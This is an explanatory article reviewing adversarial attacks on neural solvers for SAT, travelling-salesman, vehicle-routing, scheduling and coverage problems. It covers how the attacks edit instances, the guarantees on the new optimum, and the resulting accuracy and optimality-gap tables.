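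Adding or deleting a literal adds or deletes an edge, which is an all-or-nothing change, while a gradient describes the effect of small changes. Geisler and colleagues therefore let each possible edit take any strength between 0 and 1. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to move the strengths in the direction that raises the loss, shrinks them to fit the budget, and cancels any edit that would break the rules. After 500 steps, it treats each strength as the probability of making that edit and samples 19 altered formulas. It adds one made from the strongest edits and keeps whichever of the 20 has the highest loss. The budget was 5% of the literals in the formula or, for added clauses, 25% of the existing number of clauses.

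### Results on NeuroSAT

Geisler and colleagues trained their own copy of NeuroSAT for 60 epochs on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The copy roughly matched the reported accuracy of the original, which was trained on millions of formulas. The test sets contained equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so always predicting "unsatisfiable" would have scored 50%.

| Formulas | Clean accuracy | After random edits | After the attack |
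|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 variables | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50 to 100 variables | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

Most of the loss came from satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT's recall, the share of satisfiable formulas it recognises, was 79% before the attack. One random edit that used the whole 5% budget lowered recall to 74%, while a single gradient step lowered it to 26% and the full attack lowered it to below 20%. Altering 0.2% of the literals lowered recall to below 50%. The largest training formulas contain about a thousand literals, so this means changing about two. Random edits had almost no effect at any budget in that range.

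The comparison with one random edit favours the attack, which can take hundreds of steps and then choose the best of 20 candidates. Geisler and colleagues also counted how many random edits it took to find one that did as much damage as the attack. With a 5% budget, the average was 9,532 for satisfiable formulas and 4,854 for deletions from unsatisfiable ones. With a 1% budget, the averages were 1,257 and 749. They stopped at 20,000 tries, so the true averages may be higher.

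At 5%, random search would clearly take far longer to find what the gradient finds. At 1%, the gradient's advantage is smaller, because 749 runs of the network take no more compute than 500 gradient steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward run. The attack often needs fewer than 500 steps, though. The first step had most of the effect on satisfiable formulas, and the deletion attack levelled off after about 200 steps.

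The attacks on unsatisfiable formulas made them harder for the network but easier for classical solvers. Geisler and colleagues gave 100 formulas with 50 to 100 variables to two classical solvers, Glucose and MiniSAT, before and after each attack. Both solvers are exact, so the test compared their running times. Deleting literals from unsatisfiable formulas made Glucose almost six times faster and MiniSAT seven times faster, and adding clauses more than doubled the speed of both. On satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about as long as before and MiniSAT took about 40% longer, although MiniSAT's times varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

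Geisler and colleagues offer three possible causes: the training data cover only an easier subproblem, the data contain spurious cues, or the network is not expressive enough. The experiments do not distinguish between them. *MILP-SAT-GNN* (2025) supports the third, noting that graph networks can miss differences that decide whether a formula is satisfiable. It also proves that a network whose nodes start with random values can come arbitrarily close to solving any finite set of formulas, but an attacker can choose formulas outside that set.

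### Why satisfiable formulas fail more often

Selsam and colleagues found that NeuroSAT's votes begin as a weak "unsatisfiable" and switch to a confident "satisfiable" only when the network finds a satisfying assignment. The researchers could read a correct assignment directly from the literal nodes for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas. Even without an attack, NeuroSAT was right on 96% of unsatisfiable formulas but only 73% of satisfiable ones.

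An attacker can make NeuroSAT misclassify a satisfiable formula just by stopping its search from succeeding, but making it misclassify an unsatisfiable one requires creating the appearance of a solution that does not exist. Deleting literals still caused this second error in about 30% of cases, which Geisler and colleagues found remarkable.

On clean satisfiable formulas, NeuroSAT's votes usually settled on an answer after about 15 rounds. On attacked formulas, it almost never reached the right answer, and when it did, it took longer. Selsam and colleagues had shown that the network can solve larger formulas when it runs for more rounds, so more rounds might have fixed some of these failures.

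The training data make satisfiable formulas especially easy to attack. Selsam and colleagues generated formulas in pairs by adding random clauses until a formula became unsatisfiable, then negating one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. Every satisfiable formula is therefore one literal away from an unsatisfiable one, and many probably have few solutions. Deleting literals can reduce that number further, as in the example with a, b and c. NeuroSAT also has to respond to single-literal changes, since a network that ignored them would give both formulas in a pair the same answer and score 50%. A robust SAT solver has to distinguish small edits that change the answer from those that don't.

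Geisler and colleagues print one attacked formula in full. It has four variables, so there are 16 assignments to check. The attack lowered NeuroSAT's confidence that the formula was satisfiable from 100% to 0.59%, but the altered formula is still satisfiable. Its only solution, which a person can derive in a few lines, sets the first variable to true and the other three to false.

### Inserting a city into an optimal tour

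For the TSP, the attacker adds cities to a map whose optimal tour is already known. Let *w*(A,B) be the distance between cities A and B. Visiting a new city Z on the way from A to B lengthens the trip by

$$\Delta(A,B)=w(A,Z)+w(Z,B)-w(A,B).$$

Suppose we know an optimal tour of a map and add a new city Z. Let Δ(A,B) be the extra distance travelled by going from A to B through Z instead of directly. If P and Q are neighbours on the old optimal tour, and Δ(P,Q) is strictly smaller than Δ(A,B) for every other pair of cities, then inserting Z between P and Q gives an optimal tour of the enlarged map.

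The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in the new optimal tour, Z lies between some other pair, R and S. Removing Z and joining R to S leaves a tour of the old cities, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum *L*, so the new optimum is at least *L* + Δ(R,S). But inserting Z between P and Q in the old tour gives a legal tour of length *L* + Δ(P,Q), so the new optimum is at most that. Δ(R,S) is therefore no larger than Δ(P,Q), which contradicts the condition.

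The condition has to cover all pairs of cities, not just neighbours on the old tour, because the new optimal tour might use different roads. For example, four cities at the corners of a square with 10 km sides have an optimal tour of 40 km. The table gives the detour for a new city on the vertical centre line, at two heights above the bottom side.

| Pair of cities | Detour at 1 km | Detour at 4 km |
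|---|---|---|
| The two lower corners | 0.20 km | 2.81 km |
| Opposite corners | 1.25 km | 0.07 km |
| The corners of the left or right side | 5.39 km | 4.21 km |
| The two upper corners | 10.59 km | 5.62 km |

At a height of 1 km, the lower corners have the smallest detour and are neighbours on the old tour, so the new optimum is known to be 40.20 km without solving the new map. At 4 km, the condition fails because the new city lies almost on the straight line between opposite corners, which gives them the smallest detour although they are not neighbours on the old tour. However, an optimal tour on a plane never crosses itself, and a tour connecting opposite corners through the new city would have to. For maps on a plane, Geisler and colleagues therefore exclude pairs of cities that both lie on the outer boundary but are not next to each other on it. With opposite corners excluded, the lower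 corners again have the smallest detour, and the new optimum is 42.81 km.

The attacker can add several cities one after another, checking each against the enlarged map. The attack then uses gradients to move the new cities to where the solver's loss is highest. If a moved city violates the condition, the attack takes up to three steps to reduce the violation and leaves the city out if it still fails.

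The proof assumes that the starting tour is exactly optimal, but the starting tours came from the classical solver Concorde, and Geisler and colleagues describe them as near-optimal. This matters little because, by the same inequalities, the tour with the added city exceeds the optimal length by at most as much as the starting tour did.

### Results on the decision-TSP network and ConvTSP

One of the two routing targets was DTSP, a network by Prates and colleagues that takes a map and a length and predicts whether a tour no longer than that length exists. Geisler and colleagues trained it on random maps of 20 to 40 cities. They used each map twice, once with a length 2% above the optimum, where the answer is "yes", and once with a length 2% below, where it is "no". The attack added five cities and adjusted the length to match the new optimum. When a short enough tour existed, DTSP gave the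 wrong answer in most cases.

"Yes" cases again failed more often than "no" cases. Geisler and colleagues point out that a solver that builds a tour cannot wrongly answer "yes", because no tour is shorter than the optimum, but it can easily miss a good tour and wrongly answer "no". This explains the pattern less well for DTSP, which outputs only "yes" or "no" without building a tour.

The other routing target, ConvTSP, is a heat-map solver by Joshi and colleagues that learns from optimal tours. Adding five cities to 20-city maps pushed its average optimality gap past 2%, close to the 2.3% gap that farthest insertion, a simple handmade rule, leaves on clean maps. Geisler and colleagues also used ConvTSP's tours to answer the same yes-or-no question. The attack reduced its performance on the "yes" cases by a relative 10%, though ConvTSP still did better than DTSP.

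A gap of 2% is a mild failure for a delivery company, but an attack that targeted tour length directly might have found worse cases. Geisler and colleagues found it hard to pass gradients through the procedure that turns edge scores into a tour, so they instead maximised the mismatch between the scores and the edges of the optimal tour. A large mismatch does not guarantee a much longer tour, because two tours can have no roads in common and almost the same length, as in the ring of one-way roads.

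### What the design leaves open

All three solvers are small by later standards and learned from labelled examples. Selsam and colleagues acknowledged that NeuroSAT was far behind classical SAT solvers when it appeared. No published study appears to have repeated the attacks on neural solvers built in 2025 or 2026, so the results describe an early generation. Researchers still use NeuroSAT, and *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) tested it and a second network on formulas with rewired graphs, but the rewiring was based on a geometric property of the graph rather than on the solver's weaknesses.

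Zhou and colleagues note that the city-insertion attack works only on supervised solvers, because it maximises the mismatch between the network's scores and a known optimal tour. This limits how the attacker can search for cities that mislead the solver, but the proof holds for any solver. A black-box attacker could insert cities at permitted points, run a solver trained by reinforcement learning, and compare its tour with the known optimum.

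The closest recent work, *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026), tests learned solvers with changes such as adding a city at the same place as an existing one or halfway between two others. Rounding can make the expected answer wrong after such a change. Concorde rounds every distance to a whole number. Cities at (0,0) and (2,2) are 2.83 apart, which rounds to 3, while each half of the trip is 1.41 long, which rounds to 1. Adding a city at the midpoint therefore shortens the trip from 3 to 2. The study requires a separate certificate for each added city, showing that removing the city from any optimal solution of the new instance gives an optimal solution of the old one.

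Knowing the answer in advance also limits which instances an attack can produce. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) builds training formulas around known answers. To make a formula unsatisfiable, it chooses a few variables and includes every possible clause over them, which no assignment can satisfy. Making one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula with 250 variables takes about 9 milliseconds this way, compared with about 4 seconds using a classical solver. But a planted contradiction can become a spurious cue. When Selsam and colleagues trained a version of their network on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained a small contradiction, it learned to detect those contradictions instead of searching for solutions. The attacks on NeuroSAT avoid this artificial cue by starting from formulas that an exact solver has labelled, but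 every altered unsatisfiable formula still contains the contradiction from the original.

Extra constraints make sound changes harder to find. Zhou and colleagues say that the insertion argument does not extend easily to capacitated routing. Inserting Z between P and Q adds demand that may overload the vehicle, and with time windows, the detour may make the vehicle late for later customers. The argument still works if the vehicle has room for the new order and the attacker also checks the length of a separate trip from the depot, but in tightly loaded instances few vehicles have that room. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing* avoids the problem by adding a copy of an existing customer with zero demand, which cannot overload a vehicle. Any such attack also needs an optimal solution to start from, which is much harder to obtain for capacitated routing than for the TSP.

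For scheduling and packing, there appears to be no published attack with a provable answer for each altered instance. Adding an item as large as a bin raises the minimum number of bins by exactly one, and doubling every processing time doubles the best makespan, but such changes leave an attacker almost nothing to choose. In scheduling, Lu and colleagues instead guarantee only that the optimum gets no worse. *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing* (2023) measures how far an attacker can lower utilisation by reordering the items. For knapsack problems with two objectives, Liu and colleagues compare the solver's output with an approximation from a classical algorithm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances* (2024) comes closer to a known answer in packing, but it attacks a network that only chooses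 which packing algorithm to use, so the attacker can check the choice by running the candidate algorithms, without knowing the optimal packing.

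## Gradient attacks that move customers and change demands

An attacker who runs a classical solver on every altered instance can move any city anywhere without needing a proof about the new optimum. *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used an attack of this kind to produce harder training maps. Zhou and colleagues later used it to test solvers and extended it to capacitated routing. Unlike the city-insertion attack, this attack also works on solvers trained by reinforcement learning.

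### Which way to move the cities

The attacker wants a large optimality gap, but calculating the gap at every step would mean solving every map exactly. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the solver with a *surrogate*, a copy of it after a few more steps of training. If *C*(*X*) is the average length of the tours that the solver samples on map *X*, and *C′*(*X*) is the same average for the surrogate, the *hardness* of the map is

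$$H(X)=\frac{C(X)-C'(X)}{C'(X)}.$$

No tour is shorter than the optimum, so the hardness never exceeds the true gap. If the solver's tours average 6.0, the surrogate's 5.7 and the optimal ones 5.5, the hardness is 5.3% and the true gap is 9.1%. The hardness is misleadingly low on maps where the solver and the surrogate fail in the same way.

The attack then works out how the hardness changes as each city moves. Treating *C′* as a constant, and writing *L*(π) for the length of a sampled tour π, Zhang and colleagues obtain the gradient

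$$\nabla_X H=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(\pi)}{C'(X)}\,\nabla_X \log p(\pi\mid X)+\frac{\nabla_X L(\pi)}{C'(X)}\right].$$

The log *p* term moves cities so that the solver becomes more likely to choose its longer tours. The other term lengthens the tours directly by pulling cities apart. *C′* is constant here, so it affects only the step size. The attack therefore moves towards maps on which the solver's tours are long, whether or not the best tour also gets longer.

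Zhou and colleagues maximise a variant of the reinforcement-learning loss, which Liu and colleagues also use and write as

$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(\pi)}{b(x)}\,\log p(\pi\mid x),$$

where *b*(*x*) is the average length of several tours sampled on the same map. Suppose the solver is equally likely to produce a tour of length 9 and one of length 11. The average is 10, so the tours get weights of 0.9 and 1.1. Probabilities must add up to one, so the tour with the larger weight gains probability at the other's expense. This is the training rule of the Attention Model in reverse: it favours long tours instead of short ones, and it adjusts the cities instead of the network.

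### One step on five cities

The attack moves the cities along the gradient and then fits the result back into the unit square:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\left[x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\nabla_x \ell\big(x^{(t)}\big)\right],\qquad \Pi(\hat{x})=\frac{\hat{x}-\min\hat{x}}{\max\hat{x}-\min\hat{x}}.$$

The step size α sets how far the cities move. Zhang and colleagues apply the rescaling Π after every step, separately to the horizontal and vertical coordinates, while Zhou and colleagues apply it only if a coordinate has left the square.

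Suppose α is 10 and the gradient is zero except at city C, where it is (−0.01, 0.01), and city E, where it is (0.12, 0). Then C moves slightly, and E moves 1.2 to the right, well outside the square.

| City | Original position | After the gradient step | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.05, 1) |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.15, 0.625) |
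| D | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.35, 1) |
| E | (0.9, 0.1) | (2.1, 0.1) | (1, 0) |

All five cities have moved, although the gradient was zero at three of them. E's long move has squeezed the others into the left part of the map. On the original map, the tours A–C–B–D–E and A–B–D–C–E tie for the shortest at 3.27. On the new map, their lengths are 3.52 and 3.78, so a solver that still returned the second tour would have a gap of 7.3%.

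Shrinking a whole map evenly shrinks every tour in proportion, so the gap stays the same. But rescaling the two directions by different amounts distorts the map and can change which tour is best.

For capacitated routing, the attack changes customer demands in the same way. It treats them as continuous during the gradient step, then rescales and rounds them to whole numbers from 1 to 9. (The formula that Zhou and colleagues print gives 0 to 8, presumably because it is missing an added 1.) If three customers have demands of 3, 5 and 9 units and the gradient step changes these to 3.4, 2 and 14, the rescaled and rounded demands are 2, 1 and 9. The first customer's demand falls from 3 to 2 even though the gradient step raised it. Total demand falls from 17 to 12, which may change how many trips the vehicles need.

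### What the attack does to POMO

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on POMO, a constructive solver from 2020 that builds on the Attention Model. POMO starts a tour from every city and keeps the shortest. The attack took a single step of size between 1 and 100, and the researchers averaged the gaps over 1,000 instances.

| Problem | POMO's gap on clean instances | POMO's gap after the attack |
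|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 0.144% | 35.8% |
| TSP, 200 cities | 0.736% | 63.5% |
| CVRP, 100 customers | 1.21% | 3.98% |
| CVRP, 200 customers | 2.12% | 16.2% |

These gaps are real because classical solvers solved the attacked instances again. If the best tour on an attacked map is 100 km long, POMO's tour is on average about 136 km. Even the crude rule of always going to the nearest city has a smaller gap, about 25%, on ordinary random maps.

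The classical solvers Concorde and LKH3 kept optimality gaps near 0% on the attacked TSP maps. Concorde is an exact solver, so its result was expected. LKH3 is a heuristic and could have failed, so its result shows that the attacked maps are not hard in general. It doesn't show that LKH3 is robust, because the attack searched for maps that defeat POMO. Zhou and colleagues note that classical solvers may also have weaknesses.

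The attack degraded POMO's solutions far less in capacitated routing. One plausible reason is that vehicles must drive from the depot to the customers and back in any solution, so a bad visiting order affects a smaller share of the total distance. The table may also understate the CVRP gaps, because they are measured against a heuristic's solutions, which may not be optimal.

### How far the cities move

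The attack doesn't limit how far the cities can move, and the evidence suggests that it changed the maps substantially. The rise from 0.144% to 35.8% is therefore less worrying than it would be if the cities had moved only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues attacked an Attention Model on 50-city maps with a step size of 5 and used the exact solver Gurobi to find the optimal tours. The model's average gap to the optimal tour rose from 1.70% to 12.36%, and the average optimal tour became 24% shorter, falling from 5.70 to 4.35. The shorter tours must come from cities crowding together and leaving other parts of the map empty. Shrinking an entire map to 58% of its area would shorten its tour by the same amount, but the attacked maps still reach all four sides of the square because the rescaling stretches them to fit.

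The solver's tours also became shorter, falling from 5.80 to 4.86 on average. The attack is designed to lengthen them, but the rescaling more than offset this. The gap still grew because the optimal tours shortened by more. The solver's average excess over the optimum rose from 0.10 to 0.51, and dividing by a shorter optimal tour raised the percentage further.

Smaller steps did little or no damage:

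| Step size | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 12.4% | 14.7% |

The gaps for the two smallest steps are below the 1.70% that Zhang and colleagues report for unaltered maps. They do not explain this, and each average covers only 100 maps, so the small differences may be due to chance. But nothing in the table suggests that moving the cities slightly makes the solver fail badly. Zhou and colleagues used step sizes of up to 100, ten times the largest in this table, although their loss differs slightly and the same step size may not move the cities equally far.

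Li, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a solver with Zhang and colleagues' method and found that one attack step moved each coordinate by a mean of about 0.077 and a median of about 0.023. They call this a mild change and argue that the training maps stay close to uniform. As evidence, they show that the trained solver still fails on maps with large empty spaces between clusters, where its tours sometimes cross themselves.

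Whether such moves are mild depends on what they are compared with. In a square with 50 random cities, the average distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is about 0.07, so a typical large move is enough to change which cities are neighbours. The mean move is more than three times the median, which implies a few coordinates move much further than the rest. As in the five-city example, one distant city can squeeze the whole map when the attack rescales it. Li and colleagues' figures are for the gradient step before rescaling, and they come from a solver that was already training on attacked maps. The attacked maps can be too clustered for a solver trained only on uniform maps yet less clustered than many real ones.

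POMO's 35.8% is therefore better evidence that it fails under distribution shift than that it is unstable near the training data. Zhang and colleagues compared their attacked maps only with fresh uniform ones, so they cannot separate the effect of the attacker's choices from the effect of moving the cities so far. A control with random moves of the same size, followed by the same rescaling, would show how much of the damage depends on the gradient.

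An attacker can also train a network to produce hard instances if they don't need to stay close to ordinary ones. Jiang, Wu and Zhang do this for vehicle routing in *Learning to Generate Hard Instances*. They alternate between training one network that generates an instance piece by piece and another that measures how hard the instance is for a pretrained solver.

### Whether attacked maps mislead other solvers

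Zhou and colleagues also tested other kinds of solvers on 1,000 of the 100-city maps they had built against POMO. These included DIMES, a heat-map solver, and DeepACO, a neural version of ant colony optimisation. In the classical method, many simulated "ants" build random tours guided by a score for each edge, and edges in good tours get higher scores for the next round. DeepACO uses a network to supply the initial scores.

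| Solver | Gap on clean maps | Gap on maps built against POMO |
|---|---|---|
| DIMES, greedy | 14.65% | 19.29% |
| DIMES, retrained on each map, then greedy | 5.21% | 12.12% |
| DIMES with Monte Carlo tree search | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| DeepACO, 100 rounds | 5.08% | 9.71% |
| DeepACO with local search, 100 rounds | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Ant colony optimisation without a network, 100 rounds | 20.31% | 10.92% |

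Without strong search, both neural solvers' gaps rise by about five to seven percentage points on these maps, much less than POMO's. Most of the damage is therefore specific to POMO, but some of it transfers to networks with a different design. Retraining DIMES on each test map lowers its gap but does not protect it from the shift. It also takes over two hours for the 1,000 maps, compared with just over a minute for greedy decoding alone.

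The same maps are easier for ant colony optimisation without a network, and its gap falls by almost half. The attack removes most of the benefit of what DeepACO's network learned, reducing its advantage over the plain method after 100 rounds from 15 percentage points on clean maps to about one.

This fits the explanation that the maps are unlike the networks' training data. Adversarially trained copies of POMO solve the maps with gaps well below 1%, which also fits. A good search procedure can also make up for the network's poor scores. With tree search, the gap for DIMES rises almost fourfold but remains below 0.2%, and DeepACO with local search finds practically optimal tours. Zhou and colleagues did not attack such combinations of network and search directly, leaving that to future work.

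### Problems with several objectives

Some routing problems have more than one objective. A company may want routes that are both quick and cheap, but the quickest route may be expensive. A solver for such a problem returns a set of compromises, ideally the *Pareto set*, the solutions that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Researchers measure the quality of a set by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one solution in the set matches or beats.

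Liu and colleagues adapted the gradient attack to three neural solvers for these problems, EMNH, PMOCO and CNH, all built on POMO. Each solver takes a *preference*, such as 70% weight on time and 30% on money, and solves the resulting problem with a single combined objective. The attack exploits this by targeting one preference at a time. For two objectives, it goes through 101 evenly spaced preferences and, for each, alters 100 random instances to make the solver do badly at that preference. These 10,100 altered instances form the test. If the solver handles some preferences badly, its set of compromises will have poor solutions or gaps there.

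The gap in the next table is the shortfall in hypervolume relative to a classical solver, so it is not comparable with POMO's gap in tour length. The last column gives results for an attack by Lu and colleagues that edits edge costs instead of moving cities. All instances have 100 cities, customers or items, and two objectives.

| Problem | Solver | Clean | Gradient attack | Edge edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
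| TSP | EMNH | 2.15% | 2.33% | 2.53% |
| TSP | PMOCO | 3.34% | 3.23% | 2.09% |
| TSP | CNH | 1.64% | 2.12% | 1.93% |
| CVRP | EMNH | 4.11% | 4.32% | 1.93% |
| CVRP | PMOCO | 4.19% | 4.21% | 2.08% |
| CVRP | CNH | 0.62% | 3.99% | 1.69% |
| Knapsack | EMNH | −3.47% | 6.59% | – |
| Knapsack | PMOCO | −3.22% | 7.09% | – |
| Knapsack | CNH | −3.93% | 6.00% | – |

The routing results are more modest than Liu and colleagues' description of the attack as strong and consistent across all problems and sizes. They report results for 27 combinations of routing problem, size and solver, including smaller instances and a TSP with three objectives. The gap rose in 25 of them, but usually by less than half a percentage point on the two TSP versions. The increase from 0.62% to 3.99% for CNH is the largest in routing.

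The attack had a much larger effect on the knapsack problem. The negative gaps on clean instances mean the neural solvers did better than the classical reference, which tries many weightings of the objectives and can miss good compromises that no weighting selects. After the attack, the neural solvers fell 6% to 7% behind the reference, a change of about ten percentage points. Some of that change could come from the reference missing fewer compromises on the attacked instances rather than from the neural solvers getting worse.

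The gradient attack left a larger gap than the edge edits in 22 of the 27 routing combinations. This comparison is weak because in 11 of them the solver's gap was smaller after the edge edits than on clean instances. These solvers take coordinates as input, and moving a city changes its distance to every other city, so an attack designed to change single edges may be at a disadvantage.

Liu and colleagues also tested instances drawn from three other random distributions, and most of these produced smaller gaps than uniform instances. For PMOCO on the 100-city TSP with two objectives, the gap fell from 3.34% on uniform instances to 0.84% on instances from a heavily skewed gamma distribution. A shift away from the training data does not always hurt a solver, so an attack has to find one that does.

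The small effects in routing may come partly from small steps. Liu and colleagues took three steps of size 0.01, while Zhang and colleagues took a single step of size 5, though the gradients may differ in scale. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that did the most damage in trials on 50-city maps with three objectives. More steps did not reliably strengthen the attack, as the gap peaked at three steps and again at eight in runs of one to ten steps.

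Even so, training on the attacked instances helped. Liu and colleagues retrained PMOCO on a mixture of clean and attacked instances and tested it on clustered 50-city maps that the attack had not produced. Its gap fell from 1.08% to 0.06%, while retraining it the same way on edge-edited instances lowered the gap only to 0.88%.

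## Black-box attacks on scheduling, one-way routing and coverage

Gradient attacks cannot test classical solvers such as LKH3 or Gurobi, so *ROCO* (Lu, Li et al., 2023) uses black-box attacks. It tests 14 combinations of solver and problem, 13 of which involve a hand-designed algorithm. The only neural solver is MatNet, which builds tours for the asymmetric TSP.

### Why a higher cost proves a wider gap

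Let *C* be the cost of the solver's solution before the edits and *O* the optimal cost, and let *C′* and *O′* be the same quantities afterwards. The attacker may make only edits that guarantee *O′* ≤ *O*. If the solver's cost then rises, so that *C′* > *C*, it follows that

$$C'-O' > C-O \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C'-O'}{O'} > \frac{C-O}{O}.$$

The solver has moved further from the optimum in both absolute and relative terms.

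The attacker edits each problem differently. In scheduling, the attacker deletes waiting rules, and the old best schedule is still valid because it breaks none of the remaining rules. In the asymmetric TSP, the attacker halves the cost of a one-way road, so the old best tour costs no more than before.

Deleting a precedence constraint can make a greedy schedule longer. Suppose two machines have to process three jobs, where P takes 2 hours, S takes 3 and L takes 6, and S must wait for P. Whenever a machine is free, a greedy rule starts the shortest job that is ready. Only P and L are ready at the start, so both begin. S follows P and ends at hour 5, L ends at hour 6, and the makespan is 6 hours. If S no longer has to wait for P, the greedy rule starts P and S first because they are the shortest ready jobs. L cannot start until hour 2, so it ends at hour 8. The optimum is 6 hours in both cases,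 because L alone takes that long, so the deletion raises the greedy rule's gap from zero to 33%.

The guarantee applies only when the solver's cost rises. If the cost falls, the attacker can't tell whether the solver did worse relative to the optimum, because the optimum may have fallen further. Halving the lengths of random roads on 20-city maps shortened LKH3's tours by 2.7% on average. A solver whose tours stayed the same length on those maps would be further from the optimum, but the attack would count as a failure. The increases that Lu and colleagues report are therefore minimum estimates of the damage.

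It also follows that no such attack can succeed against an exact solver that runs to completion, since that solver returns an optimal solution. Any success against LKH3 or Gurobi shows that the solver did not find an optimal solution.

### How the attacker chooses its edits

Lu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing edits, with a budget of 20 edits per instance in scheduling and routing and 10 in coverage. Their baseline makes random edits and keeps the result, however the solver does on it. Random search repeats the process many times (30 in scheduling) and keeps the instance on which the solver did worst.

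Simulated annealing makes one edit at a time. If an edit changes the solver's cost by Δ, the attacker keeps it with probability

$$P=\min\left(1,\ e^{\beta(\Delta+\epsilon)/T}\right),$$

where β and ε are constants. It always keeps an edit that raises the cost, and it sometimes keeps one that lowers the cost, in case this opens the way to something worse. The temperature *T* shrinks after every edit, so such exceptions become rarer.

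The trained attacker is a neural network that takes the instance as a graph, picks one node and then a second, and edits the connection between them. Its reward for each edit is the change in the solver's cost, so the rewards from a sequence of edits add up to the total increase in cost. It trains on 50 instances and then attacks new ones, following several promising sequences at once. In scheduling, it tries at most about 180 deletions per instance, while random search makes 600. A fifth method, optimum-guided search, keeps the best few altered instances at each step and tries random edits on them.

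To save time, the attacker skips edits that could only help the solver. For example, it doesn't halve the length of a road on the solver's current tour, because that would shorten the tour.

### Scheduling rules

All three scheduling targets were hand-written rules rather than neural networks. Shortest Job First is the greedy rule from the example. Critical Path prioritizes jobs on the chain that delays everything else. Tetris treats each job as a block whose sides are its running time and resource use, and tries to pack the blocks tightly. The jobs came from TPC-H, a standard set of business database queries. The table gives average makespans, in thousands of time units, for ten test instances with 50 jobs each.

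| Rule | Clean | Random deletions | Trained attacker | Rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest Job First | 104.6 | 104.1 | 106.1 | 1.4% |
| Critical Path | 87.0 | 88.3 | 95.0 | 9.3% |
| Tetris | 82.3 | 85.8 | 94.0 | 14.2% |

Lu and colleagues rank the rules by makespan after the attack, which makes Tetris the most robust at 50 and 150 jobs and Critical Path the most robust at 100. Ranking by percentage rise in makespan would instead make Shortest Job First the most robust at every size and Tetris the least.

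The guarantee supports the ranking by makespan here. The optimum averages at most 82.3 on the clean instances, since Tetris achieves that, and the deletions cannot raise it. When each rule faces its own attack, Shortest Job First is therefore at least 29% above the optimum, Critical Path at least 15% and Tetris at least 14%. Shortest Job First looks stable mainly because its schedules were poor even before the attack. A data centre choosing a rule would still pick Tetris, but someone who has promised a finishing time would care more about Tetris's 14% rise in makespan.

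Random deletions lengthened Tetris's schedules by 4% to 5% at all three sizes, although Lu and colleagues write that random edits usually shorten the makespan. About a third of the damage to Tetris therefore occurs without an attacker. Random search, which picks the worst of 30 random instances, did nearly as well as the trained attacker, raising Critical Path's makespan by 8.1% compared with 9.3%. A data centre could encounter such an instance by chance.

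### One-way routing

Lu and colleagues attacked four solvers for the asymmetric TSP. They trained one version of MatNet the usual way, on fresh random instances throughout, and another on the same 10,000 instances repeatedly. The table shows how much the trained attacker lengthened each solver's tours, averaged over 20 test instances.

| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
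| Nearest neighbour | 12.9% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Furthest insertion | 8.6% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| MatNet, fixed training set | 0.8% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| MatNet, fresh instances | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| LKH3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

MatNet is much more stable than the two simple hand-written rules but less stable than LKH3. Lu and colleagues suggest that LKH3 does well because its local search can escape from poor tours. On clean 100-city instances, MatNet's tours were already 5.0% longer than LKH3's. By the same reasoning as for the scheduling rules, its gap after the attack is at least 7.0%.

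The 2% damage to MatNet is far smaller than the 36% gap that the gradient attack produced for POMO, but the gradient attack could move every city. Here the attacker could change only 20 of the 9,900 one-way roads between 100 cities, and only by shortening them. The MatNet result is therefore evidence about small changes near the training data, which the attack on POMO does not provide.

Unlike the training maps, these maps can have a direct road that is longer than a detour through another city, because halving a road shortens every detour that uses it. The training maps contain no such shortcuts, which might account for part of MatNet's loss. Training on maps with a few halved roads would test this.

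Lu and colleagues conclude from the two versions of MatNet that a large supply of fresh instances improves both quality and robustness. The fixed version is worse at every size, both on clean maps and under the trained attacker. But the two versions' rises differ by at most 0.2 percentage points, measured on 20 test maps, and the fixed version did slightly better under random search at 20 cities. They also connect the result to Yehuda and colleagues' argument about labelled data, but that argument does not apply to MatNet, which is trained with reinforcement learning.

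### Coverage, and the 20% loss for Gurobi

In the maximum coverage problem, a solver chooses at most *k* sets from a collection to maximize the total weight of the elements they cover. For example, a town that can afford five clinics might choose the sites that reach the most residents. The attacker adds elements to sets that the solver did not choose. This cannot lower the best achievable weight, so any loss of weight comes from the solver's new choice of sets.

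Lu and colleagues attacked a greedy algorithm and three general-purpose exact solvers: the commercial Gurobi and the open-source SCIP and CBC. On instances with 100 sets and 200 elements, they stopped the exact solvers after half a second. The trained attacker reduced the covered weight by 30% for CBC, 4.6% for SCIP, 1.5% for the greedy algorithm and 1.1% for Gurobi. At the larger sizes, with time limits of 1 and 1.5 seconds, the loss was still 27% to 28% for CBC and less than 1.5% for Gurobi.

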